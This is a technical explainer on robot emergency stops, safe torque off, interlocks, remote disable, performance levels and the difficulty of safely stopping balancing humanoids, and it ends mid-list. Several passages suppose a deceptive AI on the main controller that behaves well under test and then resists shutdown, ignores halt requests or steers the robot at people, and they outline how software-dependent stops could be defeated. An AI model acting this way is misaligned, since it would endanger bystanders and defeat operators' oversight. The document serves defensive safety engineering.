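# Kill switches and hardware-level shutdown mechanisms for deployed robots

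## What controls can stop or restrain a robot?

"Kill switch" is an everyday term for any means of stopping or disabling a machine. On a robot, it may be a red button that cuts power to the motors, a gate that halts the machine when opened, a command the owner sends remotely, a boundary on the robot's map, or a lock on the software the robot can run. The button and the gate come from factories, where they protect against accidents such as a hand in the wrong place or a program that hangs. Learned AI models now steer robots that walk, lift and carry, which raises the harder question of whether the same controls still work when an intruder has taken over the robot's computer or the AI on it pursues aims that its operators would reject. The answer depends largely on where in the machine each control acts.

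### From a plan to a moving joint

A command passes through four stages to reach a robot's limbs. An AI planner picks the next task, motion software turns the task into joint positions, motor drives turn those positions into electric current, and the motors turn current into force. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which announces the AI model that runs the company's humanoid robots, describes the upper stages. The slowest layer interprets the scene and sets goals such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". A faster network reads the cameras, touch sensors and joint sensors and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. Beneath it, a small network of ten million parameters keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. This network learned to balance the robot, even when it is standing still, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

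Further down, the work is plain arithmetic. The supplement to *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives the formula for the Unitree G1, a lightweight humanoid with 29 powered joints. The AI policy sets target angles 50 times a second, and a simple controller computes the motor torque 200 times a second:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ the measured angle of the joint, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are tuning constants. The further a joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes, and the second term damps the movement. The formula does not check whether a target is sensible or authorized, so any software that can write $q^{\text{target}}$ can move the robot.

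A motor drive is the circuit that switches battery current into a motor's windings. Texas Instruments (2025), in guidance for designers of humanoids, describes drives of 10 watts to 4 kilowatts spread through the body, all connected to a central computer by a shared data cable. Sensors at the motors send position readings back over the same cable. The robot's main controller is the computer or computers that run its AI, planning and motion software. A battery of about 48 volts feeds the drives, and without current a motor produces no torque, whatever commands arrive.

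The network link connects the robot by radio or cable to an operator's tablet, the owner's servers or the maker, and it usually ends at the main controller. A safety controller is a separate relay or safety-rated computer that can remove drive power without relying on the main controller. Much of its value comes from its simplicity. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a prototype for a remotely driven wheelchair with two computers. The main computer runs a general-purpose operating system, a network stack, four media processes and a web service, any of which can crash or hang. The second runs a single loop, with no file system or network stack. The on-board obstacle monitor can stop the chair but cannot start, resume or steer it, which limits the harm a fooled sensor can cause. The prototype is a weak example of a safety controller because it is not claimed to comply with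 safety standards, and its second computer also passes on ordinary driving commands, which makes it part of the command chain.

### Five controls on the chain

| Control | What it is | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A manually operated safety function that halts hazardous motion and stays engaged until someone resets it | Motor drives or their power supply | Removes energy, in its classic form |
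| Hardware interlock | A physical device that prevents motion unless a condition holds | Usually the same place as the emergency stop | Removes energy or withholds it |
| Remote disable | A command, usually through a network, that stops the robot or keeps it from starting | Whichever computer receives the message | Sends a request |
| Geofence | A boundary that the robot compares with its estimated position and is meant not to cross | Planning and motion software | Limits what software may do |
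| Firmware lock | A mechanism that restricts which low-level software may run or change, or that stops the device from working without authorization | The computers and drives themselves | Limits what software may do |

Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has a physical emergency stop at the rear of its body that cuts power to its motors, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, a help page for software that operates the robot. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, for a modular industrial robot, lists one stop that disconnects the drives immediately and another that brings the robot to a controlled halt and disconnects them after 300 milliseconds. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Functions* describes a safety circuit with two switches, either of which alone cuts power to the motor drives and the brakes.

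An interlock stops a robot without anyone having to press a button. Texas Instruments' *Implementing STO functionality with diagnostic and monitoring for industrial motor drives* (2019) gives the standard example, a guard door around a production cell. Workers commonly open the door without stopping the machine, and the open door triggers safe torque off, a drive function that uses hardware to block the current a motor needs to produce torque. RobCo's list also includes a three-position enabling device, a hand-held switch that permits motion only while the operator holds it halfway, so the robot stops if the operator lets go or clenches in fright.

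A robot can be disabled remotely in two ways. In the first, someone sends a stop message, which works only if it reaches the robot. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* lists a stop command from the operator's app among the events that halt the company's four-legged robot. In the second, the robot stops when it no longer receives a repeated signal, called a heartbeat. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes this scheme for Spot. One or more registered devices must keep answering a small challenge from the robot, each within its own time limit, and the motors may have power only while every device answers and none signals a stop. A lost connection therefore stops the robot, whereas with the first method it would block the stop message. Since version 3.3 of the software, however, owners can run Spot without the service.

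Geofences and firmware locks restrain a robot without disconnecting its battery or drives. UMBC's *BostonDynamics*, a set of notes on a university's robot test bed, lists geofences alongside speed caps and a shared emergency-stop policy for areas where several robots work. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* names geofencing as one way to reduce the risk of collisions. In both cases, the geofence is meant to keep a correctly working robot out of the wrong place. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* describe a mild form of software lock, in which a program can command the joints directly only if the robot has a special licence installed. Such a lock limits what a program can do next but does not stop a leg already in motion. It helps with stopping mainly indirectly, by protecting the code on which the other controls rely.

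Pressing an emergency-stop button does not always cut a robot's power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell the team built at Siemens around a Unitree G1, with an industrial emergency-stop button, a light curtain across the open side and a safety-rated controller to evaluate both. These parts follow established machine-safety practice, but the cell has no relay or contactor that could cut the robot's power. The stop signal travels by radio to a program on the G1's own Linux computer, which is not safety-rated, and the program tells the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

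### Four conditions and one test

How much a stop has to withstand depends on what has gone wrong. The mildest case is an accidental fault, such as a snapped wire or a frozen program. Engineers handle these faults mainly with duplication and timers. The stop button described in Standard Bots' *Safety* switches two inputs. Pressing it drops both at once, while a broken wire drops only one, which the control box reports as a wiring fault. Chandra and colleagues specify a timer for the wheelchair, so that the safety controller commands zero speed after five missed heartbeat signals, or half a second. Duplication works because two independent parts rarely fail at the same instant, but an adversary can make both fail together.

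The next case is an outsider who may be within radio range but has no account, key or physical access to the robot. Accounts and authenticated messages are the barriers to this person. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), anyone who operates one of the company's robots needs an account that the customer provides. Many prototypes have nothing comparable. The wheelchair's control channel, for example, is unauthenticated, which Chandra and colleagues consider acceptable only on a trusted, isolated link.

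An attacker who has compromised the main controller can run any software on it and send any command from it. Any stop that relies on that controller works only if the attacker allows it. The attacker can also falsify any report from the controller, including a status screen that shows the robot as stopped.

The hardest condition is a deceptive AI, one that behaves acceptably while observed in order to pursue aims its operators would reject. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, lists everyday obstacles to shutdown, such as systems spread over many machines, and treats systems that act to prevent humans from shutting them down as a separate research problem. Operators install a deceptive AI themselves, so there is no break-in to detect, and it can behave well through every test of the stop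 button. Ranking this condition as the hardest assumes that the AI can control everything the main controller can. An AI with narrow permissions might control fewer components than a human attacker who has taken over the whole computer.

The same test applies under all four conditions, which is to list every component that must work for the stop to succeed and check whether the adversary controls any of them. An adversary that controls even one can prevent the stop.

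An on-screen stop button handled by the main controller depends on the touchscreen, the app, the tablet's battery, the radio link, the controller's network software, the program that processes the stop, the motion software and the data cable to the drives. Any of these can fail by accident. An outsider can also jam the radio, although with a heartbeat, a regular signal whose loss triggers a stop, jamming stops the robot. If the controller is compromised, the button is useless because the attacker can delete the program that processes the stop. A heartbeat doesn't help if the same computer monitors it. Real products can be more robust. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* offers a sample program with a red STOP button on a computer screen. It uses Spot's heartbeat service, in which the robot's firmware verifies the connection to one of the registered devices, so part of the check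 runs below the application software. Whether the check would survive a compromised controller depends on whether that controller can alter the firmware or imitate the device.

A stop button wired to the motor drives depends only on its contacts, the wires and the blocking circuit in each drive. Collins (2018) explains in *How do STO inputs affect SIL3/PLe conformity for AC drives?* that this blocking function overrides all software. The drive delivers power only while voltage is present on both of its safety inputs, so a cut wire stops the motor instead of disabling the button. The stop does not rely on the main controller, so neither an attacker who has taken it over nor an AI running on it can block the stop through software. Somebody still has to reach the button, and the stop can fail if someone has bridged its contacts.

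The wheelchair's emergency stop falls between these two cases. Its signal bypasses the main computer, the network and the operator's dashboard, but it goes to the safety controller rather than directly to the motor power, so firmware there has to act on it. The button, the wire, the firmware and the controller's power supply must all work. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that if the safety controller freezes with its motor-enable output switched on, nothing on the prototype cuts the power. If the main computer were compromised, the stop's reliability would depend on whether that computer could rewrite the safety controller's firmware. Their table of single faults does not answer that question.

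### Stopping, staying stopped and being safe once stopped

A stop succeeds in the first sense when hazardous motion ends, which takes time and distance. Rainbow Robotics tells users of its four-legged robot to allow about a metre for it to stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. The wheelchair is designed to put its drive in neutral half a second after the last valid command and apply the brake one second after that.

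A stopped robot may move again if whatever ordered the motion repeats the order. To prevent this, safety engineers use a latch, which holds the stop until a person deliberately releases it. In the Siemens cell, an operator must clear the light curtain or release the button, then acknowledge the reset on a panel before the robot may move. The wheelchair requires a new session, and the remote driver must let go of a hold-to-run control and grip it again. On other machines, latching is optional. A separate hardware unit on a Husarion robot stops the motors and latches the stop when the built-in computer stops sending signals, but Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a physical switch that can turn off the latching and also determines whether software commands may change the state of the stop. The cooperation test therefore needs to be repeated for the release. If software can clear the stop,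 keeping the robot stopped still depends on the main controller, even when the button cuts the power directly.

Stopping a robot does not always make it safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that freezing a legged robot mid-stride may make it fall and that removing power may release a load. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, describes a case in which somebody withdraws a robot's authorization to operate while it is lifting a patient from bed to wheelchair. Halting on the spot could cause the injury that the rules exist to prevent. *ARC-2* therefore treats withdrawing permission and physically stopping as separate acts, and it points to the EU's AI Act, which asks for a stop procedure that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state".

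A stop that leaves a robot in a safer position can be less certain to work. Spot's stop service offers two levels. One cuts motor power immediately. With the other, the robot tries to halt and sit down before the power is cut, which protects it and anyone nearby from a fall. But sitting down requires working motion software, so the gentler stop also depends on the main controller.

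## What happens when someone presses the emergency stop?

A conventional emergency stop removes torque from a robot's motors without relying on the main controller. The signal runs from a button, through a safety relay or safety controller, to a circuit inside each motor drive. Any of these parts can fail, and much of the design work goes into making sure the robot stops if one does.

### From the button to the motor

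The button latches, so it stays down after the person lets go. SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept*, a drive maker's account of safe torque off, describes how pressing it stops the drive. While the robot runs, a safety relay or safety controller feeds 24 volts to the drive's safety input over two lines. When someone presses the button, the relay or controller switches both lines off, and the drive stops its power transistors from switching. The supply voltage to the drive stays on.

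Safe torque off blocks the switching pattern a drive uses to turn its motor. Six transistors connect the drive's direct-current supply to the motor's three windings. To make the magnetic field rotate, they must switch in a precise, constantly changing pattern, which a microprocessor in the drive computes. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, rules out the possibility that interference or a failed power component could produce a usable pattern by chance. Blocking the microprocessor's pattern is therefore enough to remove the torque.

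In one circuit that Werner and colleagues describe, each pulse from the microprocessor crosses an electrical gap to the transistors as a flash of light inside an optocoupler, a light source paired with a light sensor. The optocoupler needs a supply voltage to transmit, so once the stop circuit removes that voltage, no pulse reaches the transistors, even if the microprocessor keeps producing them. An attacker on the main controller could request any joint angle, and one on the drive's own microprocessor could generate any pulse pattern, but neither could turn the motor after a stop as long as no software can restore the optocouplers' supply.

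The drive has two lines so that one stuck part cannot prevent the stop. In Texas Instruments' design, one line controls the power supply on the input side of the gate drivers, the chips that turn the transistors on, and the other controls the supply on their output side. Losing either supply stops the motor from producing torque. Another design divides the six transistors into an upper and a lower group. Current flows through the motor only if transistors from both groups are on, so blocking either group stops the current. Texas Instruments measured 2.8 milliseconds between the first line switching off and the gate driver signalling that it was no longer ready, and 7.6 milliseconds for the second line. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers about 4 and 11 millimetres in those times.

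Some pairs of channels resist tampering better than others. One design in Werner and colleagues' guide combines the optocoupler block with an ordinary input that signals the microprocessor to stop producing pulses. A random fault in either channel leaves the other working. But an attacker who rewrote the drive's firmware could make it ignore the second channel, and the stop would then depend entirely on the first. To judge whether a stop would still work after such an attack, a buyer needs to know what each channel physically switches.

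### Why the circuit carries voltage while the robot runs

The drive needs voltage on both safety inputs to run, as Collins notes, so a cut wire stops the robot. If the button had to send voltage to stop the robot, a broken wire could go unnoticed until an emergency. The drawback of the safer arrangement is that a loose connector occasionally stops the robot needlessly.

A part that sticks on is more dangerous than one that sticks off. For example, a power switch may fail to open, or a signal may stay high after the relay has released. Texas Instruments checks for these faults with test pulses, which briefly drop a signal so that a monitor can detect whether the circuit responds. SEW-Eurodrive's drive compares the two channels and blocks the motor if they differ. The motor stays blocked until someone switches the 24-volt supply or the safety signal off and on again.

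Removing torque from a motor does not brake it, so a wheel coasts and a raised arm may drop under its own weight. For arms and lifts, *Safe Torque Off (STO) and Safe Brake Control (SBC)*, by the drive maker Synapticon, describes a brake that a spring closes and electricity holds open. A short delay lets the brake engage before the motor loses torque. Werner and colleagues calculate that, even after torque is removed, two simultaneous faults in the power transistors could jerk the shaft by up to 180 degrees, or less in a motor with more magnetic poles, although the motor could not start to run.

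### Stopping at once or under control

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, usually through safe torque off. In a category 1 stop, the drive brakes the motors under power and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on so the motors can hold their position. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard usually cited as ISO 13850, allows category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop, depending on a risk assessment.

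A Category 1 stop often brings the motor to a standstill sooner, because it brakes the motor instead of letting it coast. However, the braking may not be safety-rated. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of a drive manual, warns that nothing monitors the controlled deceleration and that the installer has to add an external safety-rated delay, after which torque is removed whether or not the motor has stopped. Werner and colleagues warn that the braking can fail unnoticed during this delay and that, in the worst case, the motor speeds up.

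A compromised controller could use that delay to keep the robot moving. If the delay lasts 300 milliseconds, as on RobCo's arm, a machine moving at 1.5 metres a second travels another 45 centimetres before the hardware intervenes, and more if it accelerates. A better version of category 1 measures the deceleration and cuts the torque as soon as the motor deviates from the expected curve. Werner and colleagues consider this version essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tonnes and could break loose if a faulty drive sped it up.

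Safe torque off needs only a simple circuit, but nearly every other safety function in a drive has to calculate speeds or positions. Drives typically do this with two processors that check each other's data, each with its own way of cutting the torque. These processors also run software, though it is separate from the main controller's. A category 2 stop relies on such calculations to monitor the robot for as long as it stands still, because power is still available to move it.

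*Fault tolerance*, a note from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, recommends cutting power only to machinery that is safe without it. This may rule out cutting power to a legged robot in mid-stride.

### Why releasing the button must not restart the robot

ISO's emergency-stop standard requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions in every operating mode. The stop must stay in effect despite any start command until someone releases the button. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; that takes a separate command.

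The person who releases the button may not be the one who pressed it, and may not know that a colleague is still behind the robot. IDEC's *Intended resetting*, a switch maker's guide to the standard, notes that the machine's instructions must therefore tell users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before they release it. Werner and colleagues add that reset should be possible only where the stop was triggered, so that whoever resets it can see whether the area is clear. If several people work inside a cell, IDEC suggests that each put a padlock on the pressed button and keep the key. Buttons that need a key for release have fallen out of favour because a key left in the button can injure the hand of the next person who hits it.

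Separate reset buttons need protection against jamming. *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, PLCnext's manual for software in safety controllers, explains that ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety parts of machine controls, calls for the reset to act on a falling signal. This means the reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, so a taped-down button cannot keep clearing stops.

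ISO also wants people to press first and think later: the design should spare them from weighing the consequences before they act.

### Gates, grips and isolators

The interlock switch on a cell's gate opens the same safety circuit as the emergency stop button. If the machine takes a long time to stop, a lock can hold the gate shut until a safety function confirms that the speed has fallen below a limit or that the moving part is in a safe position.

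Gates don't protect people who have to work inside the fence. According to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, programmers are often within a robot's reach while they teach it a task from a hand-held control unit. They rely on the enabling device, the half-squeezed grip from RobCo's list, which allows movement but must not be able to start it. Squeezing it fully has the same effect as an emergency stop. A simpler two-position grip lacks this protection against clenching, and Werner and colleagues require an emergency-stop button close by. A hold-to-run button, which is simpler still, moves the machine while someone presses it and stops it on release.

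A technician repairing a robot needs an isolator, a switch that physically separates the machine from its source of energy. Safe torque off and the emergency stop are not enough, because high voltage may remain on the motor terminals and ISO states that the emergency-stop function does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. On a mobile robot, the isolator sits between the battery and everything the battery powers, and a padlock keeps it open while the technician holds the key. A manual isolator is the strongest of these controls once someone has reached it, because no software can close it, but it is also the slowest. OSHA warns that capacitors and springs can still hold hazardous energy after the isolator is opened.

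### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving while a person reacts and the electronics respond, and then it needs room to brake. With speed $v$, human reaction time $t_h$, system response time $t_s$ and deceleration $a$, the distance is

$$d = v\,(t_h + t_s) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, about walking pace, travels about 2 metres before it stops if the person takes one second to press the button, the system takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It covers 1.5 metres while the person reacts, 0.15 metres while the system responds and 0.375 metres while braking.

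The robot covers three-quarters of that distance before the person presses the button. One second is optimistic if the button is across the room, and each further second adds 1.5 metres. A light curtain that triggers the stop automatically removes the human delay and cuts the total to about half a metre. If a person presses the button after one second but the robot only coasts, with friction slowing it at 0.5 metres per second squared, the total rises to 3.9 metres.

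Limiting the robot's speed in advance helps more than faster electronics. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a consultancy's summary of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, gives the speed limit for the reduced-speed function as 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, with the same person and the same brakes, the robot stops within about 29 centimetres.

### What a performance level counts

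Engineers grade a safety function by how often it is likely to fail dangerously. An emergency stop fails dangerously if the robot can keep running after someone presses the button. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. The International Electrotechnical Commission has a parallel scheme of safety integrity levels (SIL). Machinery needs only the first three, according to *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from DGUV, the German accident insurers. The hourly failure ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* and Texas Instruments. The last column applies them to 10,000 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year.

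| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Failed stop functions per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | none | 200 to 2,000 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 60 to 200 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1 | 20 to 60 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 2 | 2 to 20 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3 | 0.2 to 2 |

The fleet runs for 20 million hours a year. At PL d, the stop function fails dangerously once every 1 to 10 million hours, which would mean 2 to 20 dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failed stop can do harm only if someone needs it before anyone notices the fault.

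How long a fault stays hidden depends on how often the stop function is tested. For duplicated parts that engineers cannot test without interrupting the machine's work, Werner and colleagues report a maximum interval between tests of one year at PL d. At PL e, the maximum is three months or one day, depending on the circuit's structure. If only the annual test revealed failures, each would go undetected for six months on average. Between one and ten of the 10,000 robots would then have a stop function that didn't work at any moment.

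PL d may also overstate the reliability of the emergency stop. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for a robot's safety functions generally. The 2025 edition sets the emergency stop's default at PL c, according to IBF Solutions, which would mean 20 to 60 failures a year in the same fleet. The enabling device and the protective stop, which guards and light curtains trigger, keep PL d. Designers can depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment. The lower grade makes sense in a fenced cell, where ISO allows the emergency stop only as a supplement to other safeguards. It makes less sense for an unfenced robot that shares a corridor with passers-by. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the industrial-robot standard, does not cover such robots. It excludes consumer robots, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards that arise when a robot is mounted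 on a mobile platform.

Failure rates also add up across a robot's joints. Werner and colleagues note that as many as 20 hazardous movements may threaten a person in one spot, and that their combined failure rate can push a machine below its required level. A humanoid with 29 powered joints, like the Unitree G1, might need all 29 drives to block at once. Even if each achieved the best PL e figure of $10^{-8}$ an hour, the total would be $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is PL d. ISO 13849-1 lets designers assess the hazards from separate machine parts one by one, so a published rating may describe a single joint rather than the whole body. A single switch that cut battery power to every drive would avoid the need to add the drives' failure rates.

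The figures also depend on the data behind them. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023), a presentation, lists technical flaws in the standard's current edition, including a new method that assigns a performance level to components without failure data.

The hourly failure figure does not include the probability that somebody will deliberately disable the stop, whatever data it uses. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating the figure, models a control system as moving at random between working and failed states, and ISO's draft of the report assumes that the rates of these moves stay constant. This model suits failures caused by worn contacts and ageing chips. For design mistakes, such as a software error or poor shielding against interference, ISO 13849-1 prescribes precautions during development, but these do not give a probability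 of deliberate disabling either.

Suppose an emergency stop has two channels, either of which can stop the robot, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck when someone presses the button. If they fail independently, the chance that both are stuck is one in a million. That calculation no longer holds once someone bridges both channels or changes the software behind both. The 2025 robot standard has cybersecurity requirements, but ISO puts them in a different clause from the safety functions and their performance.

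### Wires, programmable safety controllers and safety networks

Two stops with the same performance level can differ greatly in how well they withstand an attack. In the simplest arrangement, the button's contacts switch a relay, which switches the drive's safety inputs. These parts have a fixed function, and changing what they do takes physical access and a tool.

Larger installations often use a programmable safety controller, which can combine many buttons and gates and stop only the affected part of a line. The emergency stop is then a block of software. PLCnext's version has settings for whether the block prevents a restart after the controller powers up and after someone releases the button, and according to the manual, the user is responsible for choosing them. Anyone who can load a new program into the safety controller can change what the button does, and attackers have tried to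 load their own programs into such controllers.

A safety network replaces the dedicated wires with messages. Synapticon's drive accepts a stop either through two wired inputs or through a safety protocol on the drive network. *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB's industrial controllers, also allows emergency and protective stops to arrive by either route. Such protocols typically add checksums, counters and time limits, so that a corrupted or missing message leads to a stop. These measures catch accidental errors, but a checksum does not prove who sent a message, and an attacker who can compute a valid one may be able to send the drive a false message that no stop is needed.

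An emergency stop with more channels gets a higher safety rating, whichever way the signal travels. In the worked examples in Wieland Electric's manual, a stop with one channel is rated PL c, a stop with two is rated PL d, and a stop with two that also detects short circuits between them is rated PL e. That ranking is right for protection against worn parts. But if an intruder has reached the safety controller or its network, a single-channel button that directly cuts motor power at PL c could be the better stop, because it has no software for the intruder to change.

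## Can a robot that must balance be stopped by cutting its power?

Cutting power to a humanoid's motors makes the robot fall over, because a two-legged robot stays upright by using torque at its ankles, knees and hips to correct its posture many times a second. Safe torque off, which cuts the power that motors use to produce torque, makes an arm bolted to the floor harmless in most cases, but it makes a walking robot fall. Whether the fall is more dangerous than letting the robot keep moving depends on how heavy the robot is and who is standing beside it.

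### How hard a humanoid falls

An object stands unaided while its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area that its points of contact mark out on the ground. A four-wheeled cart meets that condition even without power. A humanoid stands only on its feet, so its support polygon changes with every step. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) note that braked, unpowered joints are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but that engineers must assume a humanoid locked in the same way is unstable.

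A stiff robot topples like a stick balanced on its end. If its weight is concentrated at height $h$ above the ground, the time scale of the fall is $\sqrt{h/g}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.9 metres, this is 0.3 seconds, so a small lean soon doubles about every fifth of a second. Starting from a lean of five degrees, a stiff robot hits the floor in a little over a second, and a limp one hits it sooner because its knees fold.

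Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, which is an assumption, the energy available in a fall is

$$E = mgh = 66 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 580\ \text{joules}$$

A 10-kilogram weight dropped from almost 6 metres has the same energy. A real fall releases somewhat less, because the robot's bulk keeps its centre of mass off the floor, though a load in its hands adds to the total. The same robot walking at 1.5 metres a second has about 74 joules of kinetic energy, so cutting its power can release nearly eight times the energy of its walking. If it falls without bending, its head lands at about 7 metres a second.

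Whether the fall injures anyone depends on who is close enough to be hit. The IEEE group worries about a falling robot trapping a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. As an illustration rather than a proposed rule, it describes a danger zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, extended in the direction of travel. For the average humanoid standing still, the zone covers about 8 square metres, about the size of a small bedroom.

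Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot-safety vendor FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design that immediately cutting power to a walking humanoid can make matters worse, because the robot can no longer catch itself. The arithmetic supports his claim when the robot is working properly and someone is close by, but in an empty fenced cell a fall damages only the robot.

### Ways to bring it down gently

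A controlled halt keeps the legs powered until the robot has lost its forward speed. The stop signal reaches the motion software, which chooses a spot for the next foot, plants the foot there, brings the other one alongside and stands still. The choice of spot matters. In the simplest model of walking, the centre of mass stays at height $h$ and moves at speed $v$, and the robot comes to rest over its foot if it places the foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

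$$d = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

To stop from 1.5 metres a second, the robot must place its foot about 45 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. Engineers call this spot the capture point, and Prather and Keller list it among the measures a stability standard could build on. If the foot lands short, the robot tips forward over it and needs another step. A box or a patch of oil where the foot needs to land can make the stop fail.

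A balancing robot that is standing still will fall if its power is cut. The Siemens work cell described earlier avoids this by keeping the humanoid's motors powered while it stands, so only software prevents it from walking again. To lose power without falling, a robot must first be in a pose it can hold without motor torque.

A robot that must balance can sit or kneel before its power is cut. It halts, bends its hips and knees to lower its weight, and settles onto enough of its body to be stable without power. Once fully settled, it can barely fall any further, but if something interrupts it halfway down, with its centre of mass at 0.45 metres, about 290 joules of potential energy remain.

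The IEEE group outlines a scale of possible robot behaviour after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The crudest robot cuts all power at once, and a slightly better one brakes its joints to absorb energy. The next curls up, which shrinks the area it endangers and covers some of its dangerous surfaces, but it doesn't take its surroundings into account. More capable robots would sense their surroundings and choose a safe way down, and some would keep enough power in their joints to finish the movement after the main supply failed. The most advanced robot always holds itself so that it would fall away from people if it collapsed.

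The reserve power is useful in a blackout, but in an attack it could keep the robot moving after someone has disconnected the main battery, so the same cut-off has to disconnect both. The drawback of the always-safe pose is that safety depends on the planning software the whole time the robot is working.

If a fall is unavoidable, the drives can slow it. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a project for an unnamed humanoid maker in which each drive damps the movement of its joint instead of going limp. A separate safety controller for up to 30 joints calculates the robot's posture and the zones around it and guides the fall. The idea is sound, since energy absorbed in the joints never reaches the floor or a bystander. Absorbing half of the 580 joules would cut the speed of impact by about 30 percent. But this is a vendor's promotional account with no measured forces or test results,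 so how much the method helps is unknown.

All these gentler methods require the robot to keep moving after someone has asked it to stop. Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards, and Prather and Keller point out that a recovery step or a swing of the arms could introduce one. Mechanical aids avoid this conflict, and the group suggests soft contact surfaces, a low centre of gravity, airbags and overhead gantries. A gantry that holds the robot by a tether works regardless of what the software does, but it confines the robot to the space beneath it.

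### What happened with Digit

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that by the robot's third generation, a remote emergency stop was the only functional safety measure. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which meant that a communication problem could make Digit fall. This created a risk that the company had not previously accounted for.

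Stopping when the signal is lost is the cautious choice for a conveyor belt, but the same rule made Digit fall when its radio link had a fault.

Agility next added an onboard safety controller that could intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. The company also added a control pendant for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop, a controlled stop that also triggers if communication is lost. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, and the safety controller has functions rated at performance level d. A safety protocol on Digit's internal network carries stop signals.

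Even with all this, Agility keeps its deployed robots behind physical barriers wherever their movement or stability could endanger staff. It wants its fifth-generation robot to work at a safe distance from people without barriers, using onboard software to detect them. At the 2025 Automate trade show, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that no humanoid yet met this standard and complained that the industry lacked even a basic red-button stop (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wise had a product to sell, and Agility had already built such a button. The barriers are better evidence than her talk because they reduce the flexibility that is supposed to justify using a humanoid.

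### When an attacker controls the balance software

A controlled halt depends on the software that keeps the robot upright. If that software runs on a compromised controller, the attacker can ignore the request to halt and keep the robot walking, or steer it towards someone and let it drop. A deceptive AI with the same access could do the same. An onboard safety controller helps only if it can do something the main controller cannot prevent. Neither Agility nor heise gives a time limit for Digit's controlled stop or explains what happens if the balance software does not carry out the stop.

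The safety controller could handle the balancing instead, but it would then need trustworthy joint readings, a model of the body and a walking controller nearly as capable as the one it replaces. A computer able to run something like Figure's balance network would lose the simplicity that makes a safety controller dependable.

It would also be hard to certify. Prather and Keller treat balance as part of the safety system but argue that performance levels, which are based on hourly failure rates, suit it poorly. An hourly rate works for a relay, but whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on the floor, the push and the robot's pose at that instant, and it can fail to recover even when every component works. They would rather measure how often a robot succeeds under stated conditions, as engineers already do for self-driving cars. At the time of the report, no standard test existed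 for a safety function that relies on balance.

Damping a fall is easier than preventing one, so a separate controller could plausibly do it without the main controller's help. It would need to control the drives without the main controller being able to override it. It would also need its own sensors, or at least readings that the main controller could not falsify.

Bivans instead wants safety systems that respond to the robot's surroundings by choosing between slowing down, rerouting and pausing, with less reliance on what he calls "brutal" stops. This seems right for everyday hazards, most of which do not justify letting a 66-kilogram robot fall. But it is poor protection against an intruder, because each added layer of judgement is more software to attack. The robot therefore still needs the brutal stop as a fallback beneath these systems.

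### A time limit that software cannot extend

The fixed delay in an industrial category 1 stop offers a way to combine a gentle stop with a certain one. Applying it to a humanoid is design reasoning rather than a description of a known product, and it would work as follows:

1. Pressing the button sends a halt request to the main controller and, over a separate wire, starts a hardware timer.
2. The main controller uses the time to halt the robot and sit it down.
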